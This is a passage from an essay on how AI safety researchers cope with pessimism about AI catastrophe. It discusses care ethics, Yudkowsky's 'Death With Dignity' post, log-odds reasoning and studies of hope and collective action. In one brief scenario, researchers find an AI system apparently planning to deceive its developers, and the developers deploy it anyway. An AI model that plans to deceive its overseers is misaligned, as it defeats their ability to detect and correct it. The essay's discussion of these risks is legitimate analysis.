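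That comparison needs care, though, because doctors who say that a patient with metastatic lung cancer has about a year to live have records of thousands of similar patients. Nobody has such records of other civilisations that built powerful AI. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey put the risk at 10%, so it would be very premature to treat humanity as a terminal patient. Even on Carol's own forecast, she is more like a cancer doctor whose treatment has a 5% chance of working, and who keeps offering it if the patient wants it and the side effects are bearable. Temel's patients didn't have to choose between chemotherapy and palliative care, and people who worry about AI can likewise try to prevent a catastrophe while looking after each other.

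Competence matters even when the attempt fails. A surgeon who operates skilfully has given good care even if the patient dies, but one who performs a useless operation because he can't bear to do nothing is mainly relieving his own distress. Tronto gives the example of an underfunded school that tells a teacher to teach mathematics, though he doesn't know any. He may try very hard, but his pupils still don't learn mathematics, and the school can't claim to have looked after them just by giving them a teacher. If Carol spends her evenings writing posts to calm herself down and nobody reads them, there's no harm in it, but she shouldn't count it as looking after humanity.

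### Who looks after the carer

Gilligan thought people often start by looking after themselves, then come to equate goodness with self-sacrifice. At the most mature stage, they see that it makes no sense to leave themselves out of their care, because they can be hurt like anybody else. By this reasoning, Carol is one of the 8 billion people she is trying to protect, so a plan that wrecks her health does harm even if nobody else notices.

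The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe disabilities, adds that carers can't manage this alone. Looking after someone who can't survive without her leaves a carer less time to earn money or stand up for her own interests, and the person she looks after usually can't return the help. Kittay therefore thinks that other people must support the carer, an idea she takes from the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after the baby. Hospitals also have a practical reason to support carers, since nurses who care for the dying without enough help can burn out, or suffer moral distress because they know what a patient needs and can't provide it. Palliative teams already apply something like Kittay's principle to families. *Stigma about palliative care* reports that in several trials, early palliative care for cancer patients also improved their caregivers'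 mood.

Carol has a weaker claim to support than a mother with a disabled child, because she can usually take a holiday. Very little AI research is as urgent as feeding a baby. But if a catastrophe doesn't happen, humanity won't thank her, since nobody will know whether she had anything to do with it. If she needs encouragement or a month off, it will have to come from her employer, her funders and her friends.

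### Objections to care ethics

Care for particular people may not extend to strangers. In her first book on the subject, Noddings concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't form a caring relationship with them without neglecting people who already depended on her. Many readers found this hard to accept, and Noddings later gave more weight to caring about people far away. Tronto avoids the problem more directly by treating care as a political matter, since a citizen can vote for a government that feeds every hungry child even though she couldn't feed them all herself.

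Future people are harder to include, because they can't respond to care. This matters less if Carol expects a catastrophe within ten years, because most of the people she is worried about are already alive, and she knows some of them. But she can't use care ethics to decide how much weight to give the trillions of people who might live later, and her expected value calculation could depend almost entirely on that weight.

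Talk of care can also help employers exploit people. Tronto points out in *Moral Boundaries* that working-class people and people of colour, as well as women, do more than their share of caring. It's easy to praise them for their devotion instead of paying them properly. Noddings thinks institutions that provide care should be modelled on the family. *Creating Caring Institutions* says that she cites a review of welfare programmes for children, which found that the effective ones resembled families more than bureaucracies because they were responsive and didn't give up on people. That may be good for the children, but employers who call their workplace a family often want people to work at weekends. Kittay's principle gives a partial answer, since it implies that if the work is important enough for Carol to give up her weekends, someone should hire a second person.

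A third worry is that care ethicists prefer comfort to prevention. A parent cuddles a crying baby before asking what is wrong, and a movement that worked this way might spend its time consoling frightened people while the danger grew. But the parent then looks for the cause, and Tronto's definition of care includes maintaining the world as well as comforting the people in it. Under that definition, checking the brakes on a school bus counts as care even though it doesn't make any child feel better.

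Lung cancer shows why stopping at comfort would be a mistake. Palliative care improved patients' lives, but other researchers kept looking for better drugs. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* (Mitchell, Kailar and Hsu, 2026) describes how median survival for all patients with the kind of metastatic lung cancer that Temel studied rose from about 11 months around the time of the first trial to about 18 months now. For one genetic type of the disease, 55% of patients in a trial of the drug lorlatinib were still alive after seven years and their cancer had not progressed. If everyone had accepted the 2010 prognosis and focused only on comfort, those patients would have died years earlier, even with kind care.

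Better treatment then changed what good palliative care looked like, because some patients now feel well for years and don't need a monthly visit. Temel, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Stepped Palliative Care for Patients With Advanced Lung Cancer*, compared monthly visits with a lighter schedule, under which patients saw the palliative team at the start and then mainly after a change such as a hospital stay. Patients whose quality of life fell by ten points or more moved to monthly visits. According to Mitchell and colleagues, patients on the lighter schedule had no worse quality of life than those who had monthly visits from the start, but they spent less time in hospice care before they died (19.5 days against 34.6). Adjusting care to patients' needs in this way is what Tronto means by responsiveness, though the shorter time in hospice suggests that patients may have needed more care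 near the end of life.

Edwards (2009) argues more generally that the most distinctive versions of care ethics are the least plausible, and that the more plausible ones add little to the four principles many nurses and doctors already use: respect people's choices, do good, avoid harm and be fair. Those principles would also have led the neighbour to bring soup, and Edwards may well be right that care ethics and the four principles lead to the same decisions. Tronto's phases are still a useful checklist, because people who want to do good often forget to find out whether they did.

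### Work that never ends

Care work rarely ends in victory. In *Perpetual Struggle*, Norlock (2018) argues that people who fight great evils should stop expecting victory. She defines evils as terrible harms that people foresee and are to blame for, and she expects them to recur for as long as there are people, because institutions can't guarantee that everybody will behave well and each generation has to learn from scratch what the last one learned over a lifetime. She therefore rejects John Rawls's view that evils such as genocide and unjust war would eventually disappear once societies had just institutions.

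Norlock worries that stories about steady moral progress set people up for disappointment, especially those who go into public policy or the helping professions. She would rather they thought of their work as something like housekeeping. Nobody who washes the dishes expects them to stay clean for ever, and a school doesn't close when a class graduates. People who see their work this way can take pride in doing it well and in coming back to it. They can also take turns carrying these burdens, though nobody can put them down for good.

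Norlock argues that care, unlike Sisyphus's task of pushing a boulder uphill, has no endpoint that one keeps failing to reach. Someone who washes the dishes hasn't failed just because the family dirties them again at dinner. Norlock also thinks pessimists can enjoy themselves. The conservationist Aldo Leopold thought environmental decline was unstoppable, yet he loved canoeing, and his love of the outdoors kept him working to protect it.

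Much of AI safety work, like housekeeping, has to be repeated. A test that works on this year's systems may not work on next year's, so Carol or someone else may have to design another. She may find the job more bearable if she stops thinking of each new model as a defeat. She doesn't need Kant's hope for moral progress to see that this year's systems need testing.

The comparison with washing dishes fails for extinction, because people can wash neglected dishes tomorrow but can't undo extinction. If good safety work holds the risk of extinction at 1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to about 61%, but over enough centuries it still falls towards zero. Norlock's advice suits evils that people can go on resisting after a bad year. Carol can treat this year's tests as maintenance and expect to do them again,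 but some of her colleagues should be looking for ways to reduce the risk permanently.

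## What AI safety workers have said about working without hope

Carol is invented, but many real AI safety workers have described trying to do her job. The best known, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, posted "Death With Dignity" on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work. He wrote that MIRI hadn't found a way to make very powerful AI safe, that nobody else would, and that humanity wouldn't even try very hard.

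In the scenario he expected, a researcher studying the inside of an AI system sees signs that it may be planning to deceive people, and she warns her managers. They ask what to do, but nobody can tell them, because detecting such a plan doesn't show anyone how to build a system without one. The managers aren't certain the warning is right, and their rivals are close behind, so they carry on.

Yudkowsky thought that people who believed humanity was unlikely to survive would struggle to keep working if survival was their goal. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his sense, people add dignity whenever they improve humanity's odds, even if it dies anyway, rather than by accepting death calmly, an idea he called ridiculous. So he didn't regret MIRI's failed attempt to solve AI alignment. Without it, people might have died wondering whether the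 problem would have been easy if anyone had made a serious effort.

### The April Fools' joke

Near the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it's all an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" When the relieved reader asks how to choose which mental world to live in, Yudkowsky says to work out what is true.

A MIRI colleague later said, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares approved, that only the post's title and that answer were jokes. Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* in response, had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days. The colleague also said that the post was not MIRI policy and that not everyone there agreed with it. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

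Yudkowsky included the joke to give people who might panic an easy way to retreat. But it left some readers unsure whether he really expected everyone to die, which is awkward because the post argues for speaking plainly.

### Log odds as a goal

Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds. *Odds* compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. For a chance p,

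log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Because the logarithm has base 2, doubling the odds always adds one unit, called a *bit*. Doubling odds of 1 to 1 adds one bit and raises the probability from 50% to about 67%. Doubling odds of 1 to 99 also adds one bit, but raises the probability only from 1% to about 2%.

Measuring progress in bits, or doublings of the odds of survival, makes small gains look more encouraging. A researcher who puts survival at 0.1% might be more motivated by doubling humanity's odds than by adding a tenth of a percentage point, though the two are about the same. Ten projects that each double the odds would multiply them by 1,024 and take humanity from 0.1% to about 51%. Yudkowsky told readers not to count on this, because he expected only a handful of such projects and a lot more bad news.

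But choosing between projects by log odds can conflict with choosing by expected value. Suppose Carol is 90% confident in a pessimistic model of AI, on which humanity's chance is 0.1%, and gives the other 10% to an optimistic model, on which it is 50%. Project A would raise the chance to 0.2% if the pessimistic model is true, and Project B would raise it to 55% if the optimistic model is true. Each project would do nothing if the other model is true.

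| | Expected gain in probability | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 points | 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90 |
| Project B | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points | 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.03 |

Option A adds about thirty times as much dignity as option B, but B is more than five times as likely to save everybody. Carol should choose B, because an extra bit of dignity doesn't help anyone live longer if humanity still dies.

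The mistake is to average the bits across the two models. If Carol averages the probabilities first, humanity's overall chance is 5.09%. A raises it to 5.18%, a gain of 0.03 bits, and B raises it to 5.59%, a gain of 0.14 bits, so B is better in both probability and log odds. Log odds can't mislead her if she calculates them from her overall probability, but A's gain is then 0.03 bits instead of 0.90, which removes most of the encouragement.

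One commenter pointed out that maximising average log odds can mean choosing a lower average chance of survival. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival averages 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance, yet the guaranteed 0.5% has the higher average log odds. Someone maximising average log odds could even have a reason to avoid learning how good humanity's chances are, because finding out might move her estimate up or down in a way that lowers the average log odds.

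A reply in the thread compared the goal of improving log odds to sensible gambling. Someone who expects to make many more bets shouldn't stake all her money on a 51% chance of doubling it, because if she kept doing this she would probably soon lose everything. Similarly, people might try to gain bits of log odds while the odds are terrible, and think about the overall probability in the long run. This supports log odds as a short-term target, but not as what Carol ultimately wants.

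Yudkowsky seems to use probability to decide how hard to work. He says that he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was taking time partly off and trying a little less hard. This makes sense if he cares about probability, because a bit adds 17 percentage points at 50% and only a tenth of a point at 0.1%. It would make no sense if only bits mattered, since a bit counts the same at any probability. Log odds may help Carol keep her spirits up, but she should use expected value to choose her project and her hours.

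### Assuming that the plan will work

People facing terrible odds often reason that if their plan can't work, everyone will die anyway, so they may as well assume it can. This sounds like expected value reasoning, because the plan only helps if it works.

One of Yudkowsky's objections is that people don't stop at one assumption. Suppose Carol assumes that her test will catch every dangerous system, that every company will use it, and that rival countries will copy it. If each has an independent 20% chance of being true, all three are true with probability

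0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

She is now making plans for a world that almost certainly isn't hers, although no single assumption seemed outrageous.

This might not matter if Carol's plan were harmless in every other world, but she has stopped thinking about those worlds and won't notice any harm there. If the plan adds ten points to humanity's chance in the world she has assumed, which has a probability of 0.008, the expected gain is 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points. If it lowers that chance by 0.2 points in every other world, because companies trust a test that doesn't work, the expected loss is 0.992 × 0.2 = 0.198 points, more than twice the gain.

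Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do harm, partly because their inventors dismiss every objection by saying everyone is doomed anyway. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept an accurate picture of their situation and were ready when something unexpectedly went right. He also claims that in an untested field, a plan that seems 40% likely to work really has no chance. That can't be right as a general rule, since it would rule out most of what researchers try, but the arithmetic about stacked assumptions doesn't depend on it.

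*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* gives a reason to change the goal rather than the forecast. For someone who can't bear the odds, changing her psychology would be ideal but is very hard. She could persuade herself that her plan will probably work, but she would then need other false beliefs to support that one, such as that AI companies are cautious. If she changes her goal to raising the log odds of survival, she can keep all her forecasts as they are.

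Yudkowsky's "dignity" can be as poor a guide to choosing projects as honour, though, because the project that would look best on humanity's tombstone may be useless. One defender of the post suggested that people can sense which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave humanity's chances at 0%. That may be true when the choice is between investigating a warning and ignoring it, but it's less likely to be true of a last stand.

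### Lies and extreme acts

Another imaginary reader wants to lie about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky refuses because people would have to act together if a real opportunity appeared, and they couldn't do that if they had learned not to believe each other.

He also rejects breaking moral rules in a last attempt to save the world. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, meaning that such acts wouldn't work, so he would be giving up his ethics for nothing. The conclusion is a good one, but someone who thinks a violent plan might succeed could accept this argument and still go ahead. One commenter argued that rule-breaking plans were worth adopting if they improved the odds by as little as one in 100,000.

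Someone replied that most people's guesses about such tiny improvements are wrong, often even about whether the plan helps or hurts. This is a better reason for restraint, because it applies to optimists too. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that people who can't see why robbing a bank to help the poor would turn out badly should rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong, and not calculate consequences at all.

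*A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, posted later the same month, warns against acting alone. Suppose that 20 people independently consider the same harmful plan, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. So someone who thinks of a drastic plan that nobody has tried should suspect that others have thought of it too and seen what was wrong with it.

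In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky later called for governments to limit AI development worldwide and to be willing, in some circumstances, to attack a data centre that broke the rules. In a discussion of the article, a commenter who supported strict treaties cited "Death With Dignity" to warn that supporting them didn't excuse every other idea that sounded equally extreme.

### Playing to one's outs

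Many readers hated the post. One replied angrily that trying to die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up. Another said the post had brought them to tears. Ladish reported that a leading researcher had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. But one commenter found the post healthy and compared it to noticing the ground underfoot, and another said that both the post and the angry reply motivated them.

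Part of the trouble was the phrase "dying with dignity", which to most people means a terminally ill patient choosing to end their life. Ladish didn't find that inspiring, so he proposed "playing to your outs", from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that could still save a player who is losing. If only one card can save her, she should play as though she's going to draw it, because she loses in every other case. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but the new phrase makes him imagine an alert player instead of a dying patient.

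Ladish says this is different from assuming that the plan will work, though the two sound very similar, because people who have no real out should go looking for one. He adds that a plan may need several things to go right, and a person can sensibly work on one while expecting the others to fail. That seems correct. Carol can see that governments would need a good test if they enforced its use, even if she doesn't believe they will.

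But card players know what all their outs are, and Carol doesn't. A poker player who needs one of four cards, with 46 unseen, has a 4 in 46 chance, or 8.7%, of drawing one. One commenter wanted everybody who adopted the phrase to imagine someone screaming at them that they would never know all their outs. AI progress turning out to be less dangerous than expected would also be an out, and a desperate gamble could ruin it. Another commenter imagined 100 people playing to their own outs and expected many of them to get in each other's way.

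Ladish admitted that he didn't know of any outs and was working on things they might require. He was more worried that people weren't looking for good plans than that they would adopt dangerous ones. A critic replied that it's much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. So the slogan could do harm overall even if it helps most people who hear it. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. (The cult still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, which isn't very reassuring.)

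### Keeping mood separate from the forecast

Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, had written about the same problem years earlier in a series of essays on working without guilt. In "Detach the grim-o-meter", he describes people who think they ought to feel grimmer as they learn how bad things are, like a film detective whose jaw tightens as a kidnapped child gets into more danger. He argues that a person has perhaps seven to twelve levels of grimness, too few to match the troubles of billions of people. Soares would instead choose the level that suits the task in front of him. He sees nothing wrong with enjoying a picnic after looking hard at everything terrible in the world and feeling determined to change it.

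In Akash's terms, this makes emotional hope independent of epistemic hope. It requires no new belief or goal, so it carries less risk of bad planning than the other proposals. In 2014, before he ran MIRI, Soares himself reportedly thought there was only a 5% chance of programming good enough safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate later rose above 10% for a while and then fell again. However, the advice isn't much use to people who can't control their mood, presumably including Carol.

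One forum poster, writing about being at peace with doom, went further and gave up hope altogether. The poster noted that people enjoy some video games and try hard at them even though the enemies keep getting stronger until the player loses. After they stopped wishing for the feeling of doom to go away, the poster could think calmly about a doomed world and still work against doom, and suspected that meditation had helped. One commenter preferred fury, saying that as a parent he was motivated to protect his children and that public outrage might slow the technology down. He admitted that outrage also makes people less careful about the truth.

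The author then describes a strategy game that seemed completely lost. With no resources left, the author could build only boxes of dirt, but kept defending with them until the opponent got careless, and eventually won. Because the author was wrong to think the effort was futile, the story doesn't show why people should continue when their efforts really are futile.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) is much sadder than the *Quick Guide*, which has the same author. The author compares expecting doom to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everybody has it, including the author's baby daughter. The author advises readers to let the painful feelings stay. Readers may try to change the feelings by correcting a false belief or improving the world, but not by deceiving themselves or filling their days with distractions. Expecting doom sometimes makes the author's dinners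 and drives a little worse, but fighting the feeling makes them worse still.

The *Slow Guide* puts the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5%, and its author keeps working partly to be ready for an unexpected piece of luck. It rejects taking comfort from the idea that "there's a chance", but the author's attitude still counts as hope on the standard account. It also describes a temptation that the other proposals mostly ignore. A pessimist may drift towards certainty of doom because it can hurt less than being unsure, since bad news no longer disappoints.

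In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described how he copes. He dislikes drama, reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him, and simply decides to stay sane. He can sometimes get out of bed by picturing himself doing it and letting the picture become action. He insists that the picture is a plan, not a belief that he will probably get up. He doesn't expect his methods to work for many others. One reader objected that avoiding hysterics isn't enough for people whose sense of purpose depended on the world outlasting them, because they no longer know what a sane life would be. *Dying with Whimsy*, written for people who expect about two more years, is blunter and tells them to get over it and choose a better reaction.

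Soares's approach and the *Slow Guide* look best for accuracy, because people can follow either without pretending anything about the odds or their plan. But a person can still hold firmly to a forecast that was wrong from the start. A commenter on the *Quick Guide* called Yudkowsky an outlier even among like-minded safety experts, and said his confidence had often exceeded his accuracy. "Death With Dignity" is the strongest on restraint, since it rules out lies and extreme acts at length, while "play to your outs" needs a warning. No proposal is clearly the most motivating. Ladish found his own phrase much more motivating than Yudkowsky's, but he wasn't confident that most people would feel the same way.

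### Still working in 2026

MIRI's leaders have changed their methods since 2022 but kept their goal. MIRI's 2024 strategy update said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as more optimistic than its own writers about turning things around.

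For the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 copies in a forum post of the same name to celebrate "still being alive and fighting". This sounds much more hopeful than calling survival unattainable, but it doesn't show that they have become more hopeful, because campaigners who want help have good reason to sound as if help would make a difference.

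Paul Christiano, whose safety plans Yudkowsky had dismissed as having no chance of working, gives much better odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies move as fast as they can, and wants them to pause some of their research until safety catches up. At 50%, one bit of progress, meaning a doubling of the odds of survival, raises the probability of survival by about as much as it ever does. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky's own reasoning implies that this is a time to work hard.

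Less famous people have also rearranged their lives. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic that the organiser Dony Christie held in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that people from the two companies might work out a deal. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship that paid a third as much. Elliot Callender, who had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month, planned to spend the rest of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone.

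Callender also said that he now crosses the road in front of oncoming cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit. By his own figures, this makes sense only if he has less than 1 billion seconds, or about 32 years, left to live. But the risk of walking in front of moving traffic is probably far higher than one in 100 million. He has also counted only his own lost time. If his work might help save humanity, he has more reason than most people to avoid the risk.

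In 2025, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a safety writer who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, objected to pessimists who tell everyone that the situation is "totally hopeless". *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists that statement beside a September 2026 note to newcomers titled "Welcome, and also I'm sorry". It also lists a thread from 2023, when she first came across the danger, in which she wrote, "I'm angry because I love the world", describing care that didn't depend on a forecast.

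### The people who don't write

These accounts show that some people can work for years on a problem they don't expect to solve, but they are weak evidence of how many people can. Suppose 1,000 people come to believe that humanity is probably doomed, and 100 keep working while 900 give up. If half of those who keep working write about it, and only 1% of the others do, there will be 50 posts by people who persisted and nine by people who gave up. A reader who judged by the posts would think that about 85% of people persist, when the true figure is 10%.

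Those numbers are made up, but the problem is real. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto thinks that many people have left the AI industry for good because of their fears, and that the public rarely hears about them because journalists prefer stories about people who move between companies. Jacob Coxon was an exception, but even he had never spoken publicly about his fears before he resigned. People who lost hope and took jobs in unrelated fields, such as insurance, have even less reason to write about it.

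Testimony is also weak evidence about why people kept going. Yudkowsky credits his distaste for drama, but he might have stayed sane without it, and nobody can test that. The author who found peace wondered whether the feeling was a fluke that would soon pass. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* sensibly suggests trying the attitude for an hour or two and dropping it if it does harm. That's long enough for someone to find out whether they hate it, but too short to show whether it would still motivate them to work in five years.

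## Experiments: whether hope increases effort

People who describe their own despair can't know how hard they would have worked with more hope. Psychologists can get closer to an answer with an *experiment*, in which they give hopeful news to half of a group and gloomy news to the other half, then compare how willing each half is to act. Because the halves are chosen at random, any difference too big to be luck must come from the news. In a *correlational* study, researchers only measure how hopeful people are and how much they do. If hopeful people do more, hope may have made them active, being active may have made them hopeful, or cheerful friends in the movement may have made them both.

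Most of this research is about climate change and political protest rather than AI.

### Believing that change is possible

Psychologists who study protest have often found that people are more willing to join in if they believe their group can bring about change by acting together, a belief known as *group efficacy*. Smadar Cohen-Chen and Martijn van Zomeren suspected that this belief matters only if people think change is possible at all. Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action* summarises the three experiments they ran to test this.

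In the first experiment, 103 Israelis read that their group either could or couldn't change the conflict with the Palestinians through united action. The researchers chose this conflict because hope for peace was low. Which version people read made no difference to their willingness to take part in the listed political activities. But with only about 50 people reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

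The other two experiments varied hope as well. In one, 196 people in Britain read that reversing the privatisation of the National Health Service was either possible or impossible, and that the public either did or didn't have the power to bring about change. In the other, soon after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, 249 liberal Americans read similar texts about gun control. In both experiments, reading that the group was powerful made people more willing to act, but only if they had also read that change was possible.

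Bob and Carol both give their plan a small chance, so their position differs from that of someone who has read that change is impossible. The experiments contrast possible with impossible, the same distinction Kant drew. They don't show whether someone told the chance of success is 5% will work less hard than someone told it is 50%.

### Raising hope without raising effort

Later experiments gave less reason to think that hope increases effort. In *Is hope good for motivating collective action*, van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen (2019) told some Americans that serious action on climate change was possible and others that it was not a real possibility. Across three experiments with 1,020 people, those told it was possible became more hopeful but no more willing to join protests or similar action. The researchers concluded that hope about the climate mainly helps people feel better, which can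 remove the need to act.

There is a duller explanation, which is that the news hardly changed how people felt. In the first experiment, with 288 people, average hope was 4.43 on a six-point scale after the good news and 4.16 after the bad. That is a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average). The correlation between hope and willingness to act was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even if hope caused all of that correlation, the good news should have raised willingness by only about

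0.27 × 0.19 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

Detecting such a small effect reliably would take more than 10,000 people. So the experiments show that reading a hopeful paragraph changes effort very little, but they can't rule out an effect from a large and lasting change in hope.

In the same experiment, willingness to act correlated much more strongly with other feelings than with hope. The correlation was 0.52 for moral conviction about climate change and 0.48 for anger at those responsible. Carol could feel both strongly without having any hope.

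Good news can also make people complacent. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less distressed, less at risk and less motivated than those who read the pessimistic one. In a separate survey of 574 people, motivation was strongly related to negative emotions and much more weakly to hopeful ones.

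But the optimistic message was that the problem itself was getting smaller, and it's reasonable to worry less about a shrinking problem. The equivalent in AI would be telling Carol that companies have become more careful. Bob's good mood comes from pride in his colleagues, and he can stay proud of them while thinking the danger is as bad as ever. So this experiment gives little reason to expect him to slack off.

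### What the climate studies add up to

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 46 studies of hope and "climate engagement", a broad term for actions, intentions, support for policies and interest in learning more. Twenty-two of the studies were purely correlational and 24 included an experiment. The average correlation between hope and engagement was 0.18, so hope statistically explained only about 3% of the variation in engagement. The correlation depended heavily on what people were hopeful about.

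| What people were hopeful about | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 0.40 |
| A message they had just read or watched | 0.26 |
| Goals or solutions for climate change | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 0.13 |
| Climate change not being a serious problem | −0.40 |

The experiments found a much weaker effect. Attempts to raise hope increased engagement by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who had seen a hopeful message would be more engaged than about 53% of people who hadn't. The most common kind of message, that society can solve climate change, had an estimated effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and the true effect could easily be zero.

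Two other approaches looked more promising, though researchers had tested each only twice. Messages about how the reader could personally contribute had an effect of 0.18, which might be due to chance. Longer experiences, such as a training programme or a computer simulation, had an effect of 0.49. But these seem to be the two studies that had no control group and compared people with their own earlier answers. People who sign up for climate training may well have become more active without it.

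It isn't clear that hope made the successful messages work. If it did, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most, but the researchers found no such pattern after they removed one unusual study. A message might instead make people feel capable, which might make them both more hopeful and more active. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, the best message combined a warning about severe losses with information about what people could do, although a more optimistic version produced more hope.

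On this evidence, telling Carol that humanity's odds are better than she thinks would probably make little difference to her work, and the claim may be false. It may be more useful for her manager to show her that another team used her test last month to find a fault.

Effort can also produce hope. In experiments reported in *A glimmer of hope* (2025), people who did something for the environment after facing an environmental threat became more hopeful than a control group, but their fear and guilt fell by about the same amount as the control group's. Some of the correlation between hope and climate action may therefore exist because acting makes people more hopeful. This is encouraging for a frightened person who hasn't started yet, but Carol already works on the problem every day and still feels terrible.

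### Hope when the odds are poor

Bob and Carol agree about the odds, so a study that gives people different odds can't show what difference Bob's attitude makes. *Against the odds* (Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt, 2019) comes closer to showing this, with two correlational surveys of Australians who mostly wanted action on climate change but weren't confident that it would work. *The Psychology of Hope*, a thesis, reports the detailed results.

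In the first survey, about 150 people put the chance that Australians' actions would help to slow climate change at 35% on average. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their optimism at 3.3 and their hope at 4.6. Optimism rose steadily with the chance people gave, but hope rose steeply at low chances and then levelled off. Hope also correlated more strongly than optimism (0.54 against 0.36) with willingness to take actions such as supporting a carbon price or paying for solar panels.

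In the second survey, 324 people answered separate questions about whether success was possible and whether it was probable. Hope depended on whether they thought success was possible among those who cared most about the outcome, and on whether they thought it was probable among those who cared less. This fits the standard account of hope quite well, at least for people who care.

Bury and colleagues think that hope then motivates people to act when the odds are low, much as Pettit suggested. Their surveys are consistent with this, but can't show that people felt hope before they became willing to act. In the second survey, hope explained only about 1% more of the differences in willingness to act once the researchers had accounted for how much people cared and how likely they thought success was.

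Caring had the strongest relationship of all. The researchers measured how much people wanted to stop climate change and how far they identified with nature. The correlation between this measure and willingness to act was 0.63 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, higher than for hope in both. So it's plausible that someone like Carol keeps going mainly because she cares. I would be more impressed by those numbers if the questions had less in common, though: 

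it's hardly surprising that people who say they badly want to stop climate change also say they support policies to stop it.

An experiment from 2016 may come nearest to separating Bob's mood from his forecast. As van Zomeren and colleagues describe it, people who thought about something hopeful in their own lives became more supportive of social change. A hopeful thought about one's own life presumably doesn't alter the odds of political reform, so the result gives some support to Soares's advice to keep mood separate from the forecast. But expressing support in a questionnaire takes almost no effort, and Carol already supports her cause. She needs to know whether feeling better would help her finish a difficult experiment.

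### When ordinary protest seems useless

People who lose faith in ordinary politics don't always give up. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) distinguish action that follows society's rules, such as a peaceful demonstration, from action that breaks them, such as sabotage or terrorism. In three correlational surveys, they questioned 332 people during student protests against tuition fees in Germany, 156 Indian Muslims about their group's disadvantages, and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy.

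Overall, people with less faith in their group's power were less inclined towards peaceful action and more towards action that broke the rules. The researchers suggest that people who see no ordinary way to succeed may feel they have nothing to lose. They don't think such action is necessarily irrational, since a shocking act can draw attention to a cause or provoke an opponent into overreacting.

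Anger was linked mainly to peaceful action, and contempt to breaking the rules. An angry person usually wants the other side to behave better and may want to repair the relationship afterwards, while a contemptuous person has given up on the other side. In a later review, Becker and Tausch also argue that people are most likely to support radical action when they feel contempt for the authorities and have little faith in their own group.

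These surveys can't show that despair causes extremism, because people who already favour sabotage may justify it by saying that peaceful methods don't work. Tausch and colleagues cite an older laboratory experiment in which people in a disadvantaged group turned to breaking the rules when they had no way of joining the better-off group. That is better evidence of a cause, but a laboratory game is very different from terrorism.

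Even if despair is linked to support for extreme acts, nearly all pessimists could still be peaceful. If 1 in 1,000 hopeful activists would support sabotage, compared with 3 in 1,000 despairing ones, despair would triple the risk, but 997 of every 1,000 despairing activists still wouldn't support it. Yudkowsky rejected extreme acts in the same post where he said that humanity would probably die.

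Carol's frustration with her civilisation could lead her to act, or it could turn into contempt. If she is angry that a company released a system without testing it, she may write to the company or campaign for a law. But if she comes to see everyone who works there as worthless, her friends should worry more about that than about her forecast.

### Letting go of a goal

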